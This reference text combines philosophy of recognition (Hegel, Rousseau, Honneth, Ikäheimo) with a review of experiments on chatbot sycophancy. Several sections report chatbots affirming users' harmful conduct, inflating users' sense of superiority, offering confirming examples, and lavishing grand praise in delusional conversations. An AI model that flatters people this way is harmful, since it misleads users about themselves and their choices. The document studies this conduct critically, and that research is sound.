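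Ikäheimo (2009), in *A Vital Human Need*, adds that valuing somebody as useful is not the same as esteeming them. A master may value a slave's skill as he would a good tool. Ikäheimo suggests that esteem is close to gratitude, which people owe to those who contribute freely and for someone else's good. By that standard, a company that values its users for their subscriptions does not esteem them, even if its chatbot speaks to them warmly.

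### Can a chatbot recognise anyone?

By Ikäheimo's definitions, current chatbots probably cannot offer any of the three forms of recognition. Loving someone means wanting what is good for her for her own sake, and respecting her means accepting her as a joint authority over the rules you both follow. A chatbot can write that it cares and can follow a user's instructions, but caring and respecting are attitudes, and there is no good evidence that chatbots have these attitudes. Jacobs (2024), in *Digital loneliness*, argues that AI companions lack a subject who could take part in mutual recognition, and that they detect and imitate emotion without feeling any and have no concept of their own well-being or anyone else's.

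Some researchers use a less demanding idea of recognition than Hegel's. Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, understand recognition as acknowledging the other as an individual, and judge it by behaviour. When two people carry a table, each adjusts to the other's movements, and a robot could learn to do the same with a human partner without being conscious. A chatbot that remembers that a user's mother is ill, and asks after her, responds to him as an individual in roughly this sense. He may be glad of it, but he learns nothing about his worth from being asked.

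In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) took Hegel more literally and wrote prompts instructing an AI tutor to treat the learner as an autonomous subject. Tutors with these prompts scored much better than tutors without them, with effect sizes (d) between 1.34 and 1.92 across three models. The result suggests that a designer can make a tutor's replies much more like those of a teacher who recognises her pupil. But language models also played the learners and judged the lessons, so the experiment cannot show that a human pupil would feel recognised.

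Another argument begins with people who recognise machines. American soldiers in Iraq treated bomb-disposal robots as team members, and some were willing to risk their lives to save one. Nolen Gertz argues that the other party in Hegel's fight only has to appear conscious. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, accepts this as a starting point but thinks it is incomplete, because mortality matters to Hegel's fighters. She defends a one-way recognition, in which someone gives another being proper regard without that being knowing it. This helps explain why people grow fond of machines they don't think are alive. It is much less help to a user who wants the machine's regard, since the soldiers gave all the regard in their case.

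The Finnish philosopher Arto Laitinen takes a more useful middle position. He thinks the division into full persons and mere things is too crude for social robots. Their feedback mixes objective information with simulated recognition, and they can send real messages of recognition without recognising anyone. When a chess program rates a move the best on the board and adds "Brilliant!", the rating is information, like a thermometer reading, and the compliment imitates a pleased teacher. Laitinen holds that a player can enjoy this without being deceived, provided she does not treat the program as a full person.

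Under Laitinen's distinction, sycophancy removes the objective information from praise. If the program calls every move brilliant, the player has only the imitation teacher. An honest chatbot's praise can be worth having even if nobody means it. It may even be a better guide to a programmer's ability than sincere praise from an aunt who has never seen a line of code, although the aunt's pride in her is a form of love that the chatbot cannot supply.

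A chatbot's words might also carry recognition from the people who make it. Theorists broadly agree that an institution can disrespect people, because it expresses the attitudes of those who designed it or keep it going, and the same could hold for a chatbot. If a company knows that its model flatters people and leaves it that way because flattery brings them back more often, the flattery expresses the company's low regard for its users. A company that trains its model to answer them candidly shows them some respect. Brinck and Balkenius likewise blame designers rather than robots when a machine exploits people's readiness to become attached. Using Honneth's three forms of recognition, they argue that such a machine deceptively offers an emotional relationship, denies the user an equal standing and puts her in a degrading position.

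### The user's own dignity

Some philosophers think that users wrong themselves by treating a chatbot as a partner in mutual respect. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of second-personal respect. When a woman tells a man to get off her foot, she claims the authority to make a demand of him, and when he apologises, he accepts that authority. This kind of respect requires each person to recognise the other's authority. A chatbot cannot take part in this mutual recognition, but its human manner invites users to behave as if it could. Someone who begs a chatbot's forgiveness therefore submits to an authority it does not have. These philosophers call this a subtle but significant failure of self-respect, and hold that people have a duty to respect their own dignity.

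The argument works well for a user who asks a companion's permission to go out with friends, or who feels he must make amends for neglecting it. It is much weaker against ordinary politeness. People who thank a chatbot may be keeping up a habit or playing along, as an actor apologises on stage without conceding anything. To show that such a user has compromised his dignity, the critics would have to show that he really grants the chatbot authority over him. Still, their argument is a good reason for designers not to build companions that act hurt or demand apologies.

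Stern's reading of Hegel also limits the argument's scope, because it implies that mutual recognition need not involve authority. Much later in the *Phenomenology*, a wrongdoer confesses to someone who has condemned him and expects a confession in return. The judge at first refuses. When his "hard heart" breaks, Stern argues, he gives up judging, and the two recognise each other as fellow sinners. People often comfort one another this way, by admitting that they have done the same. A chatbot has no past of its own to confess, so it would be lying if it said it had done the same. But it could truthfully tell a user that many other people have made his mistake, as Rousseau's tutor tells Emile.

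### What a companion does to a self-image

Even if a chatbot recognises nobody, it can change how people see themselves. Muriel Leuenberger's post *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* begins by noting that someone whose friends laugh at his jokes may come to think of himself as funny. The post summarises her article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), and she sees both opportunities and dangers in letting an AI take on part of the friends' role.

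Conversations with a companion are almost entirely about the user, so they can prompt reflection much as a diary does. It is easier to tell a machine something embarrassing, or to go over the same grievance for the tenth time. Users can also try out versions of themselves that they would hide from other people. A young man who has never told anyone that he is gay could say so to a chatbot first. The chatbot does not need a mind for this, and its agreeableness may help him.

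Agreeableness becomes a problem when a user is wrong about himself. A companion has only his account of events and cannot watch him at a party or ask his sister what happened, so it is badly placed to correct him. If he is cruel to it, it may not object as a person would, and he may conclude that his behaviour is acceptable. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. That would help people who want a franker companion, but those who most need correcting may be the least likely to choose one.

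She also worries that a user comes to rely for part of his identity on a company that, like the chatbot, does not return his attachment. In a working friendship, both people have something invested. Some users also find that other people look down on the relationship, which makes it harder for them to feel at ease with a part of their lives that matters to them.

### The feeling is real

A user might reply to all these philosophers that the feeling of being valued is real and does him good, whatever causes it. A widower who tells a companion chatbot about his day each evening, and reads that it was a day worth having, may sleep better. Honneth's theory partly supports this reply, since he values recognition largely for the confidence and self-esteem it helps people build. If a chatbot can help build them too, his followers need to explain what its recognition lacks.

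Jacobs accepts that some people find a companion so fulfilling that they no longer feel alone, and that talking with one might let very isolated people practise social skills. If people feel loved or respected by a machine, she thinks there may be reason to widen the theory of recognition to account for it. But she objects that loneliness is more than a feeling. She treats it as a symptom of something wrong in a person's relations with others, who may overlook him or value him only for his uses. A companion can ease the symptom without changing those relations, so that loneliness merely becomes digital. "We are actually (still) talking to ourselves", she writes. She thinks people should use a companion like a cast on a broken bone, for a limited time and with the aim of managing without it.

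Companions could plausibly prolong loneliness in this way, but Jacobs does not measure whether they do. A cast can also be the wrong comparison for someone who is housebound and has outlived her friends, because she may have no one to talk to once she gives up the companion.

Ikäheimo has a better answer to the claim that only the feeling matters. He argues that lack of recognition usually harms people apart from any effect on their minds. Consider an engineer whose colleagues never ask for her opinion. If a chatbot praises her ideas every evening, she may feel much better, but her colleagues will still make decisions without her, including decisions about her own work. She also needs a say in those decisions, which only her colleagues can give her. The praise might give her the courage to speak up, or it might make the situation just bearable enough that she never does, and philosophy cannot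 settle which is more likely.

Esteem also differs from comfort because it involves a belief. A singer who enjoys applause usually takes it to mean that the audience liked her singing. If she learns that the theatre manager paid them to clap, her evening was just as pleasant, but she has lost what she cared about most. A chatbot's user, by contrast, generally knows that he is talking to a machine. If he enjoys its compliments as he would enjoy a film, they do him little harm. They become harmful if he takes them as evidence about himself, for instance by leaving his job to write novels because a chatbot that praises everyone has praised him.

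The reply therefore succeeds for comfort, because a chatbot may not need to understand someone to soothe them at three in the morning, just as a warm bath doesn't. It does much worse for esteem, because a person who wants to be good at something won't get what they want by only feeling that they are.

### If chatbots had minds

Jacobs calls machine consciousness a matter of belief, since nobody can yet demonstrate it. If chatbots had minds, a companion's affection might be genuine, and the objection that nobody is there to feel it would fail. But having a mind would not be enough to make the chatbot's esteem worth having. A dog may adore its owner, yet it cannot judge the novel she has written. A chatbot's praise for the novel would count only if the chatbot understood the book and was free to say that it was bad.

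A conscious chatbot trained to please would be in much the same position as the bondsman, and the user would really be its lord. Its affection might be sincere, but it would never have been free to withhold it. Mutual recognition would also require users to consider the chatbot's wishes and sometimes accept that it did not want to talk. A companion with the right to refuse would be much harder to sell as a friend who is always available.

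### Four questions about dependence

Rousseau and Hegel suggest four questions to ask about anyone who depends on another person, or on a machine, for approval:

1. Does the praise track real worth?
2. Does it require ranking above others?
3. Can its source judge and withhold?
4. Does the reliance leave the person free?

The list is this reference's own arrangement. Neither philosopher drew up such a test, and none of the modern writers on recognition uses it.

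The question about real worth draws on Rousseau, for whom one sign of inflamed amour-propre is a preference for seeming worthy over being worthy. Emile, by contrast, wants approval he has earned. Taylor's view that esteem requires knowledge is another reason to ask the question. Anyone can test whether a chatbot's praise depends on real worth by submitting a good essay and a bad one and comparing the replies.

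Rousseau also raises the question about ranking, and Joshua Cohen's reading of him gives it the most weight. Neuhouser's reading gives it less, because someone can want to be the best baker in town without wanting other bakers to fail. The test is whether the person would still be satisfied on learning that many others had done as well. Telling a user that his poem has improved since last month passes easily, but telling him that he is more perceptive than other people may not, even if it is accurate.

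The question of whether the source of praise is fit to judge comes from Hegel's account of the lord, though Rousseau also wanted approval to come from people who judge well. A chatbot can meet this requirement in a limited way if its verdicts depend on the work and it will give unwelcome ones. That is enough for checking code or learning chess, but someone who wants to matter to somebody needs a person who could have been indifferent to him and is not.

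The question about freedom comes from Rousseau's discussion of dependence on things and on people, and from Hegel's bondsman, who gains a mind of his own through work. It covers who controls the source, what they could make the person do for fear of losing it, whether he can disagree with it, and whether he is becoming more able to manage without it. A reader who depends completely on her glasses passes, because she has to do nothing in return for them and can read whatever she likes. A man who hides his opinions from a companion chatbot for fear that it will become less affectionate fails, even if he deserves every compliment it gives him.

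The four questions don't always matter equally. Someone who wants only comfort is not asking for praise, so only the question about freedom really applies to him. All four apply to someone who wants to know whether he is any good.

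## Experiments on flattery, self-ranking and quarrels

Experiments can test whether a chatbot's praise is deserved and whether it leads people to rank themselves above others. Researchers have counted how often chatbots side with users who behaved badly, and have asked people to rate themselves after a flattering conversation. They have also studied what happens to a quarrel after a chatbot takes one person's side. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments compared flattery with different things.

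### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They gave the models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Readers had decided against the writer in all 2,000. Another language model classified each reply by whether it explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

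Human answers to the requests for advice affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, compared with zero for humans. Stanford University (2026) gives the 49% as an average for these two collections, so it must mean percentage points, since a rate can't be 49% higher than zero. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful conduct.

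These figures probably overstate the difference between a chatbot and a friend. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues explain that the human advice came from professional columnists and from the top-voted Reddit answers. Most people's friends are gentler than columnists, who are paid to be frank. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers picked posts where the vote had gone against the writer. A thoughtful reader who disagreed with the vote on a few of them would also look slightly sycophantic. However, the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the baseline.

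The percentages also leave out replies that took no explicit position. For the typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful conduct took one, so the 47% amounts to about a tenth of all replies. That is still a lot of people being told that harmful conduct, such as forging a signature, is acceptable. To judge how informative a chatbot's approval is, a user would also need to know how often it approves of people who behaved well.

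### Better than average

A flattering conversation can raise people's opinion of themselves even when nothing about them has changed. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people had brief conversations with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes each experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

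In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the model without extra instructions. Another used a version that the researchers had instructed to validate participants' views, and a third used one instructed to question their views and open them up to other perspectives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

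The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the uninstructed chatbot and split the flattering and disagreeable conditions in two. In one version of each, the chatbot presented facts about the topic, and in the other it only validated or disagreed.

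Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeable one made them less so. The sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about gun control contains almost no evidence of how empathetic someone is, so the participants can't have been learning something true about themselves, and the praise clearly failed to track their real worth.

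The participants' self-rankings are weaker evidence about the need to rank above others, because participants only reported where they thought they stood. Rousseau's inflamed amour-propre involves wanting the higher place and minding its loss. A woman who believes she is kinder than most people may be delighted to learn that they are kinder than she had thought.

The third experiment is the most useful for designers. One-sided facts accounted for the rise in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. A company that removed the compliments but left the one-sided facts would have a less enjoyable chatbot that still made people's opinions more extreme and certain. It would do better to keep the friendly manner and balance the facts. Users are unlikely to correct the imbalance, since participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and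 the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The flattery in these experiments was stronger than what most users encounter. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that the standard models in Rathje's experiments did not affect political attitudes, while the versions explicitly told to flatter or challenge users sometimes did.

### Three weeks later

If one conversation can raise people's opinion of themselves, a dozen might raise it further. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, as part of a three-week study of personal advice. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, and everyone rated themselves at the start and the end.

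Using the sycophantic version did not significantly raise people's ratings of themselves against the average person, compared with using the neutral version (d = 0.06, p = 0.263). The difference was a little larger but still uncertain when they compared themselves with specific people in their lives (d = 0.11, p = 0.080). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this big if flattery had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. If we work back from these p-values, the true effect could plausibly be anything from just below zero to about 0.17 for comparisons with the average person, and to about 0.23 for comparisons with people the user knows. The results are therefore compatible with a small rise but not a medium-sized one.

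One possible reason this finding differs from the earlier experiments is the subject of the conversations. Someone who is told he is right about immigration may conclude that he is well informed, and so cleverer than the people who disagree with him. Ibrahim's participants talked about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. Being told that it is fine to stay up late is pleasant, but it gives a person little reason to think he is more intelligent.

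The results may also depend on which chatbot the flattering one is compared with. Ibrahim's neutral chatbot neither agreed nor disagreed, and the model removed any remaining validating language in a second pass. Rathje and colleagues also used chatbots that challenged people, which may lower people's opinions of themselves. If so, the difference between the flattering and challenging chatbots would include that drop as well as the rise from flattery.

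Or people may get used to praise. The first time a chatbot calls a decision wise, the user might think this tells him something about the decision, but by the twelfth time he knows it says this whatever he does. Ibrahim's participants could have been flattered at first but stopped responding to the praise by the end of the study. Asking them to rate themselves after every conversation, instead of only at the start and end, would have shown whether this happened. This explanation seems at least as likely as the others, and it would mean that the effect on self-ranking is real but wears off.

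The uncertain result about people the user knows should be tested in a larger study. Rousseau's villagers compared themselves with neighbours they could watch dancing, and few people worry about how they compare with the national average. A user who spends three weeks discussing his wife, his boss and his brother with a chatbot that always takes his side has many chances to conclude that he is better than they are.

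### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how this kind of side-taking affects quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. In each dispute, Reddit voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologising or changing their behaviour. In the third experiment, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot.

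| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after affirmation compared with disapproval | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the named source varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller, though not negligible, when the quarrel was real. This makes sense, because a person who was there knows far more about what happened than someone who has read a paragraph about it. If the two live-chat groups were equal in size, the reported margins of error imply an effect size of about 0.6 for feeling in the right and about 0.25 for willingness to make amends. The replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after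 an affirming one.

Participants also trusted the affirming chatbots 6 to 9% more, and often called them "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the chatbots were only repeating the participants' own views. Affirmation influenced people more when they thought the adviser was more objective.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the texts were identical. People thought better of the advice and trusted it more when they believed a person had written it, but it swayed them no more than when they believed an AI had. Tone had made no difference either. A notice that reads "You are talking to an AI" therefore probably won't help much against flattery. A notice that the chatbot tends to take the user's side might work better, because it would make the chatbot seem less objective, but this experiment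 did not test one.

The affirming replies may have had part of their effect because of what they left out. They were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view. This resembles the one-sided facts in Rathje's third experiment. A man who has snapped at his sister can read an accurate account of how tired he was and still misunderstand the quarrel if the account never mentions that she was tired too.

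### No extra blame

Ibrahim and colleagues made a different comparison and found no such effect on quarrels. They suspected that discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot might make people think worse of the other person, so they ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral version, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

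The two teams asked different questions, so both results could be correct. Someone can feel surer that he was right to leave a party early without blaming the host any more for being upset. But Cheng's experiments compared approval with criticism, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man starts at 4 on a seven-point scale of how strongly he feels he is in the right. Flattery raises him to 4.3 and criticism lowers him to 3.3. An experiment comparing the two would show a difference of one point, but flattery caused only 0.3 of it. If he also hears a neutral reply as mild approval, as Cheng's participants tended to, comparing flattery with neutrality would show a difference of less than 0.3.

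On this reading, a flattering chatbot does harm in a quarrel mainly by replacing someone who would have told the user to apologise. The harm depends on whom the user would otherwise have asked. A man whose best friend always agrees with him loses little by asking a chatbot instead, but one who would have gone to a sensible aunt may never apologise and may eventually lose a friend. A neutral assistant would not replace the aunt either, because she would have disagreed with him.

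### How much a compliment proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the exact amount by which a compliment should change someone's mind. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that her essay is good, and she shows it to a chatbot that praises 95% of good essays and 90% of poor ones. Out of 100 good essays and 100 poor ones, it would praise 95 of the good and 90 of the poor. So 95 of the 185 praised essays are good, and after hearing the praise she should think there is about a 51% chance that hers is one of them:

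P(good | praise) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

She has learned almost nothing, however enthusiastic the chatbot was. Now suppose she believes that it praises 90% of good essays and only 30% of poor ones. The same compliment will raise her confidence that the essay is good to 90 out of 120, or 75%. If she is right about the chatbot, she is right to be encouraged. If it really praises 95% of good essays and 90% of poor ones, she is much too confident, because she reasoned correctly from a false belief about the chatbot.

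If 200 students, half with good essays and half with poor ones, all made this mistake, 185 would hear praise and put the chance that their essay is good at 75%. The other 15 would hear none and put it at about 13%, because they think the chatbot rarely withholds praise from good work. The average estimate would be about 70%, even though only half of the essays are good. Students who knew the true rates of praise would average 50%. Those among them who heard no praise would lower their estimate to 33%, because the absence of praise from a chatbot this generous is much more informative than praise.

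Asking again makes the error worse. If the mistaken student changes a comma, resubmits the essay and treats the second compliment as fresh evidence, her confidence rises from 75% to 90%. A third compliment raises it to 96%.

Whether praise tracks real worth depends on how much more often the source praises good work than bad work. A teacher who warmly praises everybody's first attempt can still be informative if she is warmer about the good ones. Most users don't know how often their chatbot praises good or bad work, but they can learn something about how often it praises bad work by submitting some on purpose.

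Some users have tested ChatGPT for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user, who relied on ChatGPT while building a startup, tested it with weak business ideas and reported that it supported them regardless of merit. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or pretended to be someone else.

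The researchers estimate that only about 0.26% of the forum's users worried that flattery inflates people's sense of their own importance. They got this figure by matching word lists, and it is a poor guide to how common inflated self-importance is, because the people affected are the least likely to complain of it. Other users, some of them isolated or dealing with trauma, said they wanted affirmation for emotional support, so the calculation about the essay matters less to them.

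### True examples, badly chosen

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but is wrong about where the chatbot's examples come from. She sees some initial evidence, d₀, and uses it to form a best guess, h*, which she tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and give her examples drawn from the world as it is. Over time, she would come to favor the hypothesis that best fits the world.

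A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her an example, d₁, of the kind she would expect to see if her guess were true. She takes it for independent evidence and revises her belief in each possible hypothesis h in the usual way:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

But d₁ depended on her guess. If a large group of such users pick their guesses in proportion to how likely each one seems on the initial evidence, the examples they receive will, taken together, be distributed just as they already expected. The group's average belief in each hypothesis therefore does not change, whereas the students became too optimistic on average. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit her own guess, so she grows more and more certain of it.

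Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 to work out the rule behind them. In each round they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the chatbot then gave them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed that the numbers go up by two could see 8-10-12 and take it as confirmation without getting any closer to the answer.

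When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the researchers told the chatbot to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess and 5.9% when it had no special instructions about which sequences to pick. Confidence rose slightly, by 5.4 points, with this default chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with random sequences. The fall was healthy, because about 70% of the people who saw random sequences had not found the rule and now had good reason to doubt themselves.

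Another version of the chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. With it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default. The main obstacle was apparently the choice of examples rather than the compliments, as in Rathje's third experiment.

A number puzzle with nothing at stake supports only limited conclusions. More people also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating when the sequences were random, which may have distorted that comparison. A default chatbot may pick confirming examples because it misreads a stated guess as a request to illustrate it, rather than to flatter the user, but the effect on the user is the same.

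The same mechanism could easily affect how a chatbot answers questions about a person's worth. If a novelist asks whether she has talent, the chatbot might quote her six best sentences and say truthfully what is good about each. This would not show whether she has talent, because a bad novel can also contain six good sentences. She would learn more from six picked at random. Training a chatbot never to give false compliments would not solve this problem.

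### Advice that moderates choices

People may be harder to fool than the users in these models, because many expect flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that social scientists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

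The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after chatting with it, people who leaned towards sharing the money and people who leaned towards keeping it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided without a chat. If they had simply followed the chatbot, they would have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

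The most likely explanation is that users got useful information from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. On questions with a correct answer, talking to it made people somewhat more accurate. People's choices also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. It had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly, as we would expect if they had learned how much to discount a chatbot's agreement.

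Discounting flattery has limits. The more sycophantic chatbot moderated people's choices less than the ordinary one did, presumably because they had adjusted only to the usual amount of flattery. Even so, it did not push them significantly further apart than no chat at all. A company that suddenly made its model more flattering could therefore mislead its users for a while, even if they had handled the old version sensibly.

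Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The experiment's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average one on the market, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. Participants in Rathje's and Cheng's experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots, but those experiments compared flattery with disagreement or disapproval, so the findings may not conflict. People may well enjoy agreement up to a point and find more of it tiresome.

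This is good evidence against the claim that flattering chatbots generally make people more extreme, but weaker evidence about esteem. Few people's pride depends on how they divide up an investment, and there are plenty of relevant facts to discuss. When someone asks whether he was a bad father, his pride depends heavily on the answer, and the chatbot has only the facts he gives it. He may know that chatbots flatter and still believe one that tells him he was a good father.

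### Praise in delusional conversations

In extreme cases, users stop discounting the chatbot's agreement altogether. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which a chatbot agrees with a user's hunch, then with a bolder version of it. In this model, even an ideally rational user can end up sure of something false.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, 391,562 messages in total. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. It told one person that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. In 3.6% of messages,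 it claimed that other people admired the user or soon would.

Praise like this fails both tests. It is unrelated to the quality of the physics, and it depends on ranking the user above others, because a discovery can only be historic if everyone else has missed it.

The sample is very unusual, though, and Moore and colleagues themselves say it is not representative, so the 37.5% does not apply to chatbots in general. The participants were volunteers who believed that a chatbot had harmed them. Many came through a support group for such people, and some had already appeared in news stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They used a language model to classify the messages, and it agreed with the majority of human judges 78% of the time in a sample that people checked.

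Researchers also cannot tell from the logs whether praise caused the delusions. Conversations tended to go on longer after a message of this kind, which might mean that grand praise keeps people talking. But a user who already believes he has overturned physics is likely both to draw such praise from a chatbot and to keep talking to it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who never became deluded. The companies have those logs, and Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

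## Three weeks of advice from a flattering assistant

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice ask about everyday decisions, such as whether to lend a brother money or skip a friend's wedding, and they go on seeing the brother and the friend afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues studied how flattery affects those relationships in five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States between January and April 2026. They preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. One study followed people for three weeks, and the other four were single sessions that help explain its results.

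### Three versions of one model

All the assistants were versions of GPT-4o. The researchers changed its behaviour with a system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not see. One prompt was enough to make it sycophantic, but the neutral version also needed its second pass because models already tend to agree. The challenging version had the neutral prompt plus an invented exchange, hidden from the participant, in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

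An ordinary chatbot probably falls between the sycophantic and neutral versions, so a company that made its usual assistant less sycophantic would probably see smaller effects than these.

### Support from friends and from the assistant

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Some then rated how important it would be to get emotional support, esteem support (reassurance about one's worth and abilities), information, and certainty from a particular person close to them. Others rated the same four kinds of support from an AI chatbot. People wanted esteem support more from someone close to them than from a chatbot (d = 0.64). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 74% of those thinking of someone close to them rated esteem support as more important than the average person thinking of a chatbot did.

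Hegel would have expected this, because he thought acknowledgement is worth having only from someone we acknowledge in turn. A more ordinary explanation is that few people like to say they want a machine to reassure them.

In the second study, 391 people talked with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and reported how much of each kind of support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored much higher on esteem support (d = 0.73). People say they look to friends and family for reassurance about their worth, but they also reported getting a good deal of it from a few minutes with a flattering assistant.

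Although the two effect sizes look similar, one measures what people want and the other measures what they felt they got. The second study also did not compare the assistant with an actual friend. Esteem support in this sense is closer to validation than to esteem as Honneth understood it, because participants rated how supported they felt, and they could feel fully supported in a foolish plan.

### The effort of being understood

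In the third study, 592 people described a problem and named the person they would normally take it to. They then talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and estimated how much effort it would take for that person to understand them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected it to take more effort (d = 0.18).

That is a small effect. With about 300 people in each group, its true size could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 0.34. The effect did not detectably vary with how close participants were to the person they had named.

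Participants may have been right to expect that talking to a sister would take some effort. She has to be free to talk, she asks awkward questions, and she may already have heard their mother's version. But random assignment should have made the sisters in the two groups similar, so the groups' different expectations can hardly both have been accurate on average. The study did not follow anyone into the later conversation, so it cannot show whether flattery made people too pessimistic or the neutral assistant left them too optimistic. The expectation could matter either way, because someone who expects a difficult phone call is more likely to put it off.

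### What changed in three weeks

In the three-week study, participants with an assistant talked to it four times a week, for at least seven turns each time, and chose their topics from a list of 16. About 84% completed all 12 sessions.

Participants using the sycophantic assistant shifted towards it for advice, and by the end they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Some of the apparent change since the start could be due to wording, because the first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general and the later ones asked about the participant's own assistant. Later comparisons between the groups are not affected, because all groups answered the same questions.

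People with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The gap is about what we would see if one person in five had rated their social life a point lower. Both averages are well above the middle of the scale, so people in both groups were mostly satisfied. Flattery made no difference to their general mood.

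The sycophantic assistant may not have caused the whole gap. The neutral assistant withheld the reassurance that people usually get even from an ordinary chatbot, and three weeks without it might have made its users' friends seem warmer by comparison. The group without a chatbot could have helped settle this, but it answered surveys only at the start and end, so we can't compare it with the others week by week.

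The time participants spent with other people did not change. This seems to conflict with *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group met more people in person, spent more time socialising and were a little less lonely. However, Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with less flattering ones. If every assistant takes up some time that would have gone to other people, a comparison between assistants will not show it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, likewise links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people.

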